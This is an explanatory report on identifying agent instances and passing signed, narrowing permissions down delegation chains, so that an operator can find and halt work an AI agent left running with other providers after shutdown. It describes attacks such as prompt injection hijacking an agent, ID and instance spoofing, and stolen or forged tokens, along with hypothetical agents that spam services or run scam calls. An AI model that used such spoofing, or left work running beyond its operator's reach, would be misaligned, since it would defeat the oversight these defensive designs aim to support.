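# Agent identifiers and the tracing of model calls back to the AI agent that made them

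## What has to be found and stopped when an agent has called other models

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that plans a task and carries it out, mostly by using other software to do things like search the web, edit files and run code. Increasingly, that other software is itself a model. An agent with a large job may send a hard sub-problem to a stronger model, or hand a whole task to another company's agent and collect the result hours later. Researchers and engineers have proposed attaching information to each such call, such as an identifier or a signed permission, so that anyone who finds the call later can work out which agent made it.

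Shutdown is one reason to trace model calls back to the agent that made them. Switching off an agent does not necessarily stop the work it gave to others. Someone who wants that work stopped too has to learn that it exists and then get the people who run it to act.

### The parties to a call

The word "agent" can mean a product, a configuration or a single running copy, and shutting an agent down requires identifying the running copy. One configuration may run as thousands of copies at once, according to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call one such copy an *agent instance*. Each instance has its own user, interaction history, tools and memory. They compare it to a process in an operating system, which has its own number even when the same program is running several times. Instances of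 the same model can behave quite differently, because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them, so someone may want to stop one instance and leave the others running.

The *originating agent* is the instance that first hands out the work and whose shutdown is in question. Its *operator* is the person or organisation that runs it and can switch it off. A *recruited model* is an existing model or agent, run by someone else or on another machine, that the originating agent calls to do part of its task. Usually a company, the *model provider*, runs the recruited model on its own computers and answers requests to it.

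A provider sees only a few things about a request that comes in over its API (application programming interface), the channel through which programs use a model. The request carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. The provider also sees the network address the request came from and the content, meaning the prompt and the model's reply. By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may include this content for up to 30 days, though customers can opt out with its approval. A customer may also add a label for the end user behind each request. OpenAI recommends these labels but doesn't require them, and the customer chooses the string. If OpenAI detects serious abuse, it can then block that one label instead of the whole organisation.

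None of this identifies an agent instance. If a company runs five hundred agents on one key, the provider sees one customer making many requests. Keys usually belong to a user or a device, as Chan, Kolt and colleagues observe in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), and adding the AI system's name to the request would prove little, since any attacker could add the same name. Network addresses change, and several users may share one. If the request comes through a *relay*, such as a reseller that forwards it under its own account, it carries the relay's key.

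Providers can still trace a good deal with the data they have. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company traced over 16 million exchanges, spread across roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three rival AI laboratories. Its investigators compared network addresses, payment methods, timing and other data about the requests, and in one campaign they identified individual researchers. But they had whole campaigns to analyse, and they identified organisations and people rather than agents. Someone trying to stop what one agent has just started may have only a single request to look for, and little time.

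### Work that ends with its caller, and work that outlives it

The simplest kind of call is a single request and reply, in which the agent opens a connection and waits for the model's answer. If the agent stops running while it waits, the connection closes. OpenAI customers cancel this kind of request by closing the connection, so there is nothing left to find. OpenRouter, which resells many companies' models through one account, states that breaking off a streamed reply immediately stops the model for "supported providers", which include OpenAI and Anthropic. With other providers, the model presumably keeps writing an answer that nobody will read, but this does little harm because a single reply ends by itself.

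Other calls keep running even if the caller disconnects. OpenAI offers a background mode of this kind for tasks that take a reasoning model several minutes or longer. The caller sets one field in the request and gets back an ID. Stopping the job takes a separate cancel call with that ID and an API key. According to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, customers can cancel a response by ID only if it began in background mode.

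With a hosted agent, the provider runs the whole agent, including its tools and files, on the provider's own machines. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* advertises sessions that work on their own for hours and persist through disconnections, and hosted agents that can start and direct other agents. Under Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments*, a customer can also have a new session start automatically at set times, such as every Friday evening. Pausing the schedule prevents later sessions but doesn't stop any that are already running. A schedule is also awkward to shut down because the operator may find no running work, only an instruction to start some later.

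Any calls the recruited model makes must also be found and stopped. If that model is itself an agent, it may send requests, start background jobs or call hosted agents, and the originating agent may have no record of them.

The two groups differ in what produces the next step. A recruited model's work stops with its caller if the model needs another message from the caller to go on, but it continues if the provider's machines, or a rented machine, produce the next step by themselves. The length of the job matters much less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the second situation as a policy problem. It says that when an agent keeps running after the user session that authorised it ends, the organisations involved should have decided in advance whether its credentials expire, pass to someone else or need fresh authorisation.

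### Agent A at noon

Suppose that an operator shuts down an agent, Agent A, at noon. In the course of the morning Agent A has done the following:

1. It has sent a direct request to provider Q and is still waiting for the reply.
2. It has started a six-hour job with a hosted agent at provider R, at eleven o'clock, through a reseller.
3. It has started an open-weights model, that is, a model whose parameters anyone can download and run, on a rented machine. That model itself calls provider S.

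The request to Q ends within moments, because the connection closes. The hosted agent at R keeps running until 5 p.m. R's customer is the reseller, so R may never have heard of Agent A or its operator. The rented machine keeps running until somebody stops it or stops paying for it. The firm that rents it out knows that the machine is busy, and S knows that requests are arriving under some key, but neither has an obvious reason to connect this activity with an agent that no longer exists.

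Agent A had all of this information, including the ID of the job at R, the login for the rented machine and the key for S. If the information was only in the agent's working memory, shutting the agent down may have destroyed the best record of what there was to stop, leaving the operator with bills and network logs. A well-designed agent with no malicious aim would leave the same things behind if it was doing its job efficiently.

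### Finding, authenticating, halting

Stopping the leftover work takes three steps, and success at one of them does not bring the next.

Somebody first has to find the work, which means establishing that it exists, where it runs and that it belongs to Agent A. Linking it to A is the hard part. Ordinary logs record individual actions correctly, but *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that they often don't show which actions belonged to the same delegation or how authority spread from one agent to the next. R's logs may show every step the hosted agent took but contain nothing that leads back to A.

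The party that receives the order to stop then has to *authenticate* it, which means checking that it is genuine and comes from someone entitled to give it. If a provider ended jobs on the strength of any plausible email, its customers' competitors could easily shut down their work. A direct customer can show its entitlement with its API key. A's operator cannot do this for the job at R, because it has no account there and the job belongs to another company. The protocols that agents use to talk to each other do not solve this problem. The two main ones are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting models to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) of 2025, for agents that work together. Both define how agents communicate but leave open who they are, according to *AIP* (2026), a proposal for a new identity protocol. When one agent delegates a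 task to another, neither protocol verifies the first agent's authority or records the delegation, so the recipient has nothing to check a later stop order against.

Finally, somebody has to halt the work, and this can fail even when the work has been found and the right person is asking. The service may have no working stop control. For the A2A cancel call on its own platform, Google Cloud tells customers to expect no further task updates "if supported", and even then the work could continue after the updates end. The control may also act late. According to *Cancelling a Run*, a cancel call in Agno, a software framework for building agents, only records a request to stop the run. The run ends at its next checkpoint, an operation already in progress may finish, and the agent's effects on the outside world are not undone.

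The control may also reach only part of the work. When a customer interrupts one of Anthropic's hosted agents, the model's current response stops immediately, though the interrupt can take longer if tools are running. But Anthropic's *Session event stream* warns that the interrupt does not end the agent's open "workflow runs", which can keep the session going. To close such a session, Anthropic's *Session operations* advises customers to message the agent asking it to stop its runs, or to wait until they end. Archiving the session may end an open run or may fail with an error. So even when a customer has found the work, holds the right key and is dealing with only one company, the recommended way to halt the work depends on the agent following the request.

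Stopping an agent's work is easier when one company runs all of it. In an Anthropic session with several agents, a single interrupt that names no thread reaches all the active threads, which is possible because Anthropic runs them all. No single company runs the work that Agent A left behind, so each firm has to pass the stop order to the next. Even then, an order that reaches a firm may not stop the work. If S blocks the key it has been receiving, the model on the rented machine loses the use of S but keeps running.

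R could also close the reseller's account without finding A. This would very likely end A's job, along with those of all the reseller's other customers. One practical use of better tracing is to avoid such a blunt measure.

### The terms in the proposals, and four views

An *identifier* is a unique string that refers to one agent instance, which can send it with its requests. Chan and Kolt's group compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to look up that plane's records. The identifier alone doesn't prove which agent sent a request, since anyone who has seen the string can copy it.

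A *credential* is signed data that proves who the sender is or what it may do. The issuer computes the signature with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the credential came from that issuer and that nobody has altered it. A *token* is a compact credential that travels with a request and usually has an expiry time. Such tokens are already common on the web, for example when one app gets permission to read someone's calendar in another. But Chan and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that such a token works for only one service and cannot link the activities of sub-agents to the agent that created them.

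A *delegation chain* is the sequence of parties a task passes through, from a person to an agent and from that agent to the next. Designers generally want *attenuation* along the chain, meaning that each step may narrow the permission it received but never widen it. For example, an agent with permission to read and edit a folder could let a recruited model read the folder, but could not let it spend money. *Revocation* is the withdrawal of a credential before it expires. It removes the permission but does not necessarily stop a job that is already running. *Attestation* is signed evidence about the software or machine that produced a request or a record, such as a processor's statement of which program it loaded.

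The Singapore document lists three purposes for giving agents traceable identities: letting others check whom they are dealing with, attributing actions afterwards, and supporting intervention when a system malfunctions or causes harm. The first two require only information, but intervention, which Agent A's operator wants, also requires someone who can act on that information.

There are four main views on how to make calls between agents and models safer. The first is that every running agent should have its own identifier and send it with each request, so that whoever is handling the work can tell which agent it came from. The second is that agents should pass signed permission down the delegation chain, narrowing it at each step, so that every piece of work carries proof of who authorised it. The third is that the companies along the chain should keep shared audit logs, backed by attestation,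 so that an investigator can reconstruct who handed what to whom. The fourth is that providers and services should limit what any caller can do, whichever agent it is.

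## The case for giving each running agent its own identifier

Most of the written case for identifying each running copy of an agent comes from a group around Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, January 2024) described the problem. An agent may call copies of itself through an API, or train or program another agent, if that is a cheap and fast way to do part of a job. Stopping the agent from causing further harm may then mean acting on those sub-agents too, and nobody had a method for telling when an agent had created one. The paper proposed identifiers, live monitoring and activity logs as remedies. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, June 2024) worked out the identifier in detail, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) placed it among other shared systems that agents may need,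 such as ways to certify an agent or undo its actions.

One particular instance of an agent does the harm, but the traces of what it did are spread across all the services it used, under different accounts or addresses. To connect them, an investigator needs an identifier that stays with the instance from service to service. The identifier also has to be unique to that instance, or anyone acting on it will affect other agents as well. Chan and colleagues want people to be able to act on one agent across many companies' computers, much as an administrator can restrict a single process on one machine.

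### What an ID contains

An ID in the June 2024 design has two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier takes the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. All instances of a system share the first half, and the second half is unique to each instance. Agent A's identifier might be `research-assistant-4:7f3a9c`. A service that later received a request from `research-assistant-4:b20e11` could identify the sender as a different running copy of the same product. If the underlying model changes, the first half should change too.

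Attributes are any information relevant to the instance, whether written into the ID or linked from it. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest three: a system card, which is the developer's description of the system and its test results; a database of incidents involving the system; and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants. The "agent card" in the earlier January paper could also name the user, the developers and the company supplying the computers, and record whether a person or another agent had started the instance. Sending all this is technically easy, because requests to services are text and an identifier can go in a header.

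The ancestor and descendant links matter most for shutdown. An instance's ancestor is the instance that created it, and its descendants are the instances it created. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an instance to run a personalised influence campaign. The instance creates many others, each aimed at one person. An investigator who finds one of them can follow its ancestor link to the source, then follow the source's descendant links to the others, including any that nobody has reported.

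The paper sets out rules for when the company running the instances should create new identifiers and link them to existing ones. A new chat gets a new identifier, but a saved session that the user reloads keeps its old one, since earlier incidents may still explain its behavior. If the user regenerates a reply and then continues from both versions, each branch gets its own identifier and a link to their common ancestor. An instance assembled from several others gets a new identifier linked to each of theirs.

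All of these rules work only if the company can detect when a new instance is created, and often it can't. A user might write a program that queries two hosted instances and merges their answers, and neither host would detect that a third system now existed.

The design can keep the user's identity private. A bank or a forum might see only the identifier and the operator's name, while the operator or a trusted intermediary holds the user's identity until an authority with good reason asks for it. The design leaves open how long an ID should remain available after its instance has stopped. Chan and colleagues compare this to the fixed periods for which banks must keep records. A record that disappeared along with Agent A would be useless to anyone trying to repair the damage the agent had caused.

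### Three ways to fake an ID

Chan and colleagues describe three attacks on an ID and match each to a defence that already exists.

Tampering means changing an ID between its author, usually the operator, and its recipient. Someone who controlled the connection between Agent A and provider Q might swap in another agent's ID, and Q would attribute the request to the wrong agent. The proposed defence is TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic and reveals any change made in transit. But TLS protects each connection separately. If a reseller receives A's request and opens a new connection to provider R, TLS does not ensure that the reseller forwards the ID unchanged.

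ID spoofing means making up an ID and attributing it to an author who never issued it. For example, a fraudster could put a reputable company's name in the attributes of an invented ID. The defence is for the author to sign its IDs digitally, with a trusted third party confirming that the key belongs to the author. A signature would also expose a reseller that altered the ID, but not one that left it out.

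Instance spoofing is harder to catch because the ID is genuine. The attacker copies Agent A's signed ID and attaches it to requests from another agent, and the signature is still valid. The June 2024 paper proposes binding the ID to the particular output it accompanies, and refers to C2PA, a standard for recording where images and other media came from. In such a scheme, the signature covers the content as well as the identifier, so an ID copied from one request to another fails the check. For a long exchange, the output's author could also chain the successive records together cryptographically.

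An ID can pass every check and still give wrong information, because its accuracy depends on its author. Chan and colleagues set aside the question of whom to trust, but they note that even an honest author can make mistakes. For example, by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card from its launch, so a valid ID could have led to an outdated description.

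If the checks fail, an innocent person may be blamed. An attacker could send spam or run cyberattacks under Agent A's identifier, and A's user might lack the expertise to show that the ID system was at fault. The paper therefore advises investigators not to treat IDs as their only evidence, or as conclusive. The same caution applies to a provider deciding whether to end a customer's six-hour job because an identifier matches.

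### A faulty agent and a ring of scam callers

The June 2024 paper tests the design on hypothetical cases, not in a trial. In one case, a user runs an agent that continually looks for things to watch and buy. It visits search engines, shops and discussion forums, and gives its ID to each. Then it malfunctions, perhaps by chance or because of a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. It spams the forums and floods other services with malformed requests. Each service sees only its own problems, but all of them find the same ID in their logs. They block the agent and report it to the operator, whom they can contact using the information attached to the ID. After receiving several complaints about one ID, the operator investigates that instance and may shut it down.

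API keys would not link these complaints, because the forum and the shop each issued their own key and neither key shows that the same agent held both. The forum can revoke its key and perhaps block the network address, which ends the spam there, but the agent can still move to a new forum. The single-service tokens common on the web, which follow the OAuth standard, have the same limitation, and they are not used when two agents deal with each other directly.

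Chan and colleagues claim only a modest benefit for the ID in this case. The services could notify the user instead, and a user with a decent interface might well notice the problem and switch the agent off. The ID would then be a backup for users who are careless or have many agents running in the background. It is unclear how much damage such a malfunction would do, and an operator may ignore the reports it receives.

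The second case is closer to Agent A's, because the work is spread over several companies. A user sets up an agent to carry out telephone scams. The agent creates sub-agents, possibly hosted by different companies, and directs each to make calls through a telephone service. The service stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. The ID names the company running the sub-agent and links to the original agent. Some victims complain to the telephone company, which tells the police. The police take the IDs to the companies that run the sub-agents, with a warrant if they need to see the logs, and follow the links to the original agent and its user.

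Tokens would fail here because the sub-agents could each reach the telephone service through a separate account and share no credential. Revoking one sub-agent's token would not stop the others from calling.

Without IDs, the police could still trace the sub-agents if the telephone company had recorded their network addresses, since internet providers could help. Chan and colleagues accept this, and on a conservative view they expect IDs only to save time in such an investigation, not to make it possible. Saving time is a modest benefit in a fraud inquiry but matters much more in a shutdown. Agent A's job at R ends at 5 p.m., and an inquiry through internet providers and a court is unlikely to find the agent by then.

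They also concede that a scammer could choose companies that do not issue IDs, or run the agents himself. They reply that the telephone service could refuse access to any agent without an ID.

### Getting services to ask, and governments to take it up

The proposal relies on services to give operators a reason to attach IDs, since few will do so for their own sake. A service might slow down requests from agents that lack an ID, or let agents that show one skip the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. The proposal draws on the history of HTTPS, the secure form of the web's main protocol. HTTPS became normal without any central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about sites that did not use it.

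The 2025 paper identifies a weakness in the comparison. An ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas a tool for reviewing or reversing an agent's actions helps even the first operator to install it. A service that deals with both agents and ordinary programs would also struggle to require IDs, because ordinary programs have none. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend only limited experiments, concentrated where agents move money or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. Their examples do not include calls to another company's model. The January paper comes closer by suggesting that large requests for computing power may merit an identifier. Tracing delegated work would require model providers to ask for IDs too.

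International guidance included the idea by July 2026. The Singapore document, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes traceable identity the second of its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, people should be able to trace an action to the agent that took it, the party that agent was acting for and the permission it had. The principle combines unique, verifiable identifiers with credentials that have a defined scope, that expire, and that the agent cannot pass on. One of its stated purposes is to let people intervene when a system malfunctions or is harmful.

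The document then divides the work among several parties. Model developers should supply verifiable information about a model's origin and capabilities, and signal major changes such as fine-tuning. Agent developers should build systems for issuing credentials and authenticating agents, and design agents to carry proof of who authorised them. Operators, which the document calls deployers, should set identity policies that suit their use and manage credentials throughout their lifecycle. Cloud platforms should tie credentials to a trusted environment, so that a stolen one does not work elsewhere. This principle does not specifically assign anyone to record which sub-agents an agent has started. Controls for stopping an agent come under a separate principle, interruptibility.

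The same document describes several efforts to put agent identity into practice. Google Cloud gives each agent an identity bound to the environment it runs in. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its outgoing web requests so that a receiving site can tell them from an impostor's, but the signature does not by itself show which of the agent's many running copies sent a request. A Chinese standards committee is working on identifiers for both agent packages and instances, a division much like the two halves of Chan's identifier, and China's internet regulator wants a central platform for looking up registered agents. The document also reports that software that coordinates agents increasingly creates, clones and destroys short-lived ones at speed, which makes it unworkable to give each of them long-lasting credentials.

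Some officials have also asked for agent IDs, chiefly to control what agents may do. *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026) reports a plan, announced by Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, for the state to issue personal ID numbers to AI assistants. People would then not have to give an assistant access to all their rights and data, and officials could limit, supervise and trace what it does. However, if several copies of an assistant ran under one number, that number would be less specific than an instance identifier.

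In August, Doug Cossa, the US intelligence community's chief information officer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, called for a common identity system covering AI agents (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). He wants an agent's identity to be the basis for deciding what it may do. According to PYMNTS, he said that the government did not yet have a unified system across its agencies and that his office planned to begin pilots in the autumn.

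### Agent A at noon, with IDs in place

Suppose everyone who dealt with Agent A had adopted the scheme. The direct request to Q needs no link, because it ends when the connection closes. For the rest, the following records would have to exist at noon.

| Record | Who would hold it | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| A's identifier, with its operator's name and contact details | The operator, and each company that received A's ID | The operator issues the ID when A starts |
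| Link from A down to the hosted agent at R | The operator | R returns the new agent's identifier through the reseller at eleven o'clock |
| Link from the hosted agent up to A | R | The reseller passes on A's ID with the job |
| Link from A down to the model on the rented machine | The operator, and perhaps the rental firm | A, or the software it runs on, reports the new model |
| Link from that model up to A | S | The model sends its own ID, including its ancestor, with each request |
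| Links from R's hosted agent to anything it has started | R, and any companies the hosted agent called | Each new instance gets an ID linked to its creator's |

The downward links could make shutdown quick. The operator opens A's record, finds the job at R and the rented machine, and sends both firms the identifiers they need. The operator doesn't need A's working memory for this, as long as it stored the record somewhere else. If the operator signed A's ID, it could sign the stop order with the same key, and R could check that both came from the same party. R might still hesitate, because its customer is the reseller.

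Upward links alone would help the operator less. In both invented cases, somebody complains, and the search runs from the harm up to the agent responsible. At noon, nobody has complained about Agent A's leftover work, so the operator would have to send A's identifier to every company that might be running some of it and ask each to search its records for descendants. A's bills may name the reseller but not R, and S has dealt only with the rented machine. A registry of agent IDs might tell the operator whom to ask. Chan and colleagues list the need for one as an open question.

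Two links in the table depend on parties with little stake in the outcome. The June 2024 paper says that a service receiving an ID should make it visible to those whom the agent's actions affect, as a bank would show it to the other party in a payment. By the same reasoning, the reseller should forward A's ID to R, but the paper's scheme does not require this. The rented machine has no hosting company to assign the model an ID, so the software there would have to request one. Chan and colleagues imagine an automatic service for this, similar to the one that issues free security certificates to websites, and leave the details to later work.

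They also acknowledge that a user can easily avoid an ancestor link by copying the inputs of one instance into a new one by hand, which leaves the company running both with no record that they are connected. The company could compare the inputs of a user's instances for similarities, but the authors consider such measures more invasive and perhaps appropriate only in high-stakes settings. The comparison would not help with Agent A, because no one company holds all the inputs.

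Agents delegate work much as that user starts a new session. Agent A writes a description of the task and sends it as a fresh prompt, which need not contain anything that identifies A. R can link the job to A only if the software that makes the call attaches A's ID and the reseller doesn't remove it.

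## The case for passing signed permission down the chain

On the second view, each request should carry signed permission for the action requested, and services should refuse requests that lack it. The main attraction of this view is that it gives resellers a reason to pass the permission on. A reseller loses nothing by stripping an agent's identifier from a request, but if provider R refused every job that came without proof of who had authorised it, the reseller would have to pass that proof on or lose the sale.

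*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) works out a version for one agent acting for one person. The design, which builds on co-author Alan Chan's agent IDs, should let a service verify that its caller is an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular user, and that this user has permitted the action. At present, people often write an agent's limits into its prompt, where a prompt injection can override them and the service can't see them. In one of the paper's examples, a text-only agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with a physician's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it the patient's whole record, including a video assessment that the agent can't process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the physician overlooks its standard caveat about missing information. If the login had included the agent's limits, the portal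 could have requested that a human review the video.

South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) is a broader survey of the problem, published by the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for logging in online. The survey describes much current practice as impersonation, in which the agent acts under the person's identity, so a service's logs often show the person doing everything the agent did. Under true delegation, the credential identifies both the person and the agent.

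### The first token

South and colleagues start from OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard. The user logs in with an identity provider, registers the agent there, and then issues the agent a delegation token. A service that deals with the agent receives three tokens:

- The user's ID token, which the identity provider signs, is the same one that an ordinary login produces.
- The agent-ID token carries an agent ID much like the one Chan and colleagues designed.
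- The delegation token, which the user signs, states what the agent may do and until when. It can also include an address for reporting what the agent did.

The delegation token refers to the other two, for example by containing a hash of each (a short fingerprint that changes if the original changes), so nobody can reuse the permission for a different user or agent. The service checks the user's signature, confirms that the other two tokens are genuine, and compares the request with the permitted scope and time.

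A computer can make that comparison only if the scope is precise. South and colleagues consider plain-language limits too ambiguous to enforce on their own, since "sensitive data" can mean different things in different places. They recommend listing the files, databases and web addresses an agent may use, which is easier than listing every task it may attempt. A language model could turn "read and write the project folders, but not the financial ones" into formal rules for the user to review. South and colleagues leave the reliability of that translation to later work. It matters because a signature protects a rule whether or not the rule is correct.

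All this covers only the step from a person to an agent. When the agent calls a model the user doesn't know about, someone has to issue another token for that model.

### Exchanging one token for another

One way to pass permission on is to ask a server for a new token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), the standard usually known as RFC 8693, defines how. A program sends a token it holds to an authorization server, which issues tokens. This `subject_token` identifies the party on whose behalf the program is asking. The program can add an `actor_token` to identify whoever will act, and can name the service it wants to reach and the permission it wants there. If the server approves the request, it issues a new token, which can have narrower permissions and a very short life, such as the sixty seconds in the standard's worked example.

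The new token can record the hand-over in an `act` claim, short for "actor". After a second exchange, the earlier `act` claim sits inside the later one. For Agent A's job at R, the token might include:

```
{
  "aud": "provider-r.example",
  "sub": "operator.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "reseller.example",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-a" }
  }
}
```

Here `aud` is the service that should accept the token, and `sub` is the party whose authority it carries. The outer `act` identifies the current actor, the reseller, and the inner `act` identifies Agent A.

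R can do very little with that inner entry. Jones and colleagues require the recipient to base access decisions only on the top-level claims and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as "informational only". R may therefore log Agent A's name and search for it later, which would help to find the job. But if the operator shuts A down at noon and a new request arrives at one o'clock with A two steps back in its history, R may not refuse the request for that reason.

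The history may not be reliable either. The *chain splicing writeup*, a post to the OAuth mailing list, points out that the standard does not require a signature on each step. R has to trust that whichever server issued the final token copied the earlier steps correctly. A draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking a delegation path over several exchanges. It proposes six ways of doing so, which differ in how much of the path a recipient can see. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), finds a similar gap in how different kinds of token represent the actors.

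Each exchange also needs a server that all the parties accept. This is easy within one company. According to South's survey, existing OAuth methods work well there as long as the agent acts while its user is present. But a chain from Agent A's operator through a reseller to R crosses three companies, each probably with its own server. Someone would have to arrange for R to accept tokens that originated with an operator it has no contract with.

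### Tokens that any holder can narrow

The alternative is a token that its holder can restrict without contacting anybody. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the best-known design. A macaroon is a token with a list of conditions, called caveats, and a service grants a request only if every caveat holds. Anyone with a macaroon can add caveats and pass the result on, but cannot remove existing ones.

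The construction uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. Suppose the operator's file service, which has a secret key *K*, gives Agent A a macaroon for its files. The service picks a random number and computes the first code. Each new caveat then uses the previous code as its key:

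- *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, random number)
- *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "folder = market-data")
- *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "operation = read")

The macaroon contains the random number, the caveats and only the latest code. Agent A receives *s*₀, adds both caveats and passes on *s*₂. The recipient could add a third caveat, using *s*₂ as the key. It would need *s*₁ to remove "operation = read", and it can't recover *s*₁ from *s*₂. When a request arrives, the service recomputes the sequence from *K* and checks that the last code matches.

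Only a party that knows *K* can make this check. A service can therefore check its own macaroons, but R could check one from A's operator only if the operator gave R the key, which would also let R forge the operator's macaroons. Biscuit, a later format that the Eclipse Foundation now hosts, avoids this problem with public-key signatures. A Biscuit token is a sequence of blocks. The signature on each block covers the block's content and a public key for the next one, so whoever holds the matching private key can add a block. Anyone who knows the first signer's public key can verify the whole sequence, and verification fails if a block has been altered or removed.

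South's survey compares the two approaches mainly on speed and control. Token exchange adds a delay at each step but keeps policy in one place, while offline narrowing suits loose networks of agents but makes permission harder to withdraw. Token exchange could also help an operator find leftover work, because an authorization server takes part in every exchange and could record who received a token. Offline narrowing creates no such record, so the operator that issued the first token may never learn that a second or third one exists.

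### The Agent Identity Protocol

*AIP*, the March 2026 proposal for a new identity protocol, builds on Biscuit and adds features that a token format lacks, including a way to look up an agent's public key and rules for sending tokens over MCP, A2A and ordinary web requests. Its compact format is a single signed token of 356 bytes for an agent that calls a tool directly. Its chained format is a Biscuit token for work that passes through several agents. An agent cannot extend a compact token into a chained one, so if it decides to delegate halfway through a job, it needs a newly issued token.

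The person or system that starts the work creates the first block of a chained token. This block sets the permitted actions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the number of times agents may delegate the work (three by default). Each agent that passes the work on adds a block, signs it with its own key and states the purpose. A block that widens the permission fails verification. The agent that did the work may add a completion block with the cost and a hash of the result, but nobody else checks that block by default.

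The evaluation ran Python and Rust versions of the software on one laptop-class machine, an Apple M3 Max. Over 1,000 runs, the Rust version verified a compact token, which covers a single step, in 0.049 milliseconds on average. A chained token with five delegation steps took 0.745 milliseconds in Rust and 0.447 in Python, whose library checks the policies less thoroughly. Each delegation step adds 340 to 380 bytes. Including the first block, the five-step tokens measured 2,196 bytes in Python and 2,448 in Rust, well below the 8,000 or so that fit in a web request's headers. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which one agent delegated to another, the protocol took about 2.4 milliseconds out of 2.7 seconds, so computing time isn't what keeps companies from adopting such chains.

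The security results are weaker evidence. The 600 attack attempts were six attacks repeated 100 times each:

1. using a tool outside the permitted scope
2. delegating more often than the first block allows
3. presenting an expired token
4. presenting a token signed with the wrong key
5. leaving the purpose blank
6. altering the token

AIP rejected all 600, and a set-up without signatures rejected none. But the repetitions add little, because a verifier that rejects an expired token once will reject it a hundred times. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the attacks and missed the second and fifth, which break rules that ordinary tokens don't have. The tests show that the software enforces AIP's rules. They don't cover an agent that does harm with tools it has permission to use, which is outside the proposal's scope. Nobody had yet run the protocol in a production system with real users.

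### A broker that checks every call

AIP relies on each service to check the token it receives. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, put a single checkpoint, which they call a broker, between agents and their tools. They assume that an attacker may have complete control of what any agent's model writes, and they set five security goals:

1. A hijacked agent cannot use more authority than somebody explicitly delegated to it.
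2. Each delegation step can only narrow the authority.
3. A thief cannot use a stolen credential away from the workload that received it, a workload being a particular running program.
4. The operator can promptly withdraw a compromised agent's authority.
5. Every privileged action is attributable to a delegation chain.

Each agent first proves to the broker which workload it is. When an agent delegates, the broker issues a new short-lived token that has narrower permissions and is tied to the receiving agent's workload. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token without using a model and logs the delegation chain. This adds a workload check to token exchange, so a program can't use a copied token unless it can also prove it is the right workload.

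For comparison, Dantuluri and Sundi built a runtime that follows what they consider common practice. It gives the first agent one broad credential, passes that credential unchanged to every sub-agent, and lets the model decide what to allow. The broker blocked four kinds of attack that succeeded against this runtime, including a replayed token and a compromised sub-agent. It also resisted 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 randomly generated delegation scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could take any of 8,100 actions with the broad credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

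The contrast between 8,100 and 1.5 depends on how large the simulated environment was and how small the tasks were. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and give more weight to the finding that a sub-agent's reach matches the size of its task, however large the environment becomes. That seems right, and it would hold for any system that properly enforced narrow permissions. The tests used no live model. Dantuluri and Sundi both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the roughly 160 lines of test code.

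In one test, the attacker succeeded by presenting a stolen token together with the victim's workload identity. Dantuluri and Sundi say the design assumes this won't happen, which is fair, but the third goal then depends entirely on reliably establishing which program is calling. A company can do that on machines it controls. South's survey points out that such identities don't extend naturally to organisations that share no infrastructure, so for a job on R's machines, A's operator would have to take R's word for which program is calling or ask for attestation.

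Within one organisation, though, the broker would solve much of the problem of finding where an agent's permission went, because it issues every token. An operator that shut down an agent could query the broker for the tokens that descended from that agent's token and the workloads that received them. This would not be enough to trace all of Agent A's work, which left the organisation at eleven o'clock.

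### The chain for the job at R

Written out with AIP's fields and invented values, the chain that reaches R at eleven o'clock could look like this:

| Field | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Operator | Agent A | Reseller |
| Recipient of the permission | Agent A | Reseller | Hosted agent at R |
| Permitted actions | Read and edit the market-data folder, search the web | Read the folder, search the web | Read the folder, search the web |
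| Spending limit | $50 | $20 | $15 |
| Delegation steps allowed | 3 | | |
| Purpose | | Six-hour market study | Run the study on a hosted agent |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. | 5:30 p.m. | 5:30 p.m. |

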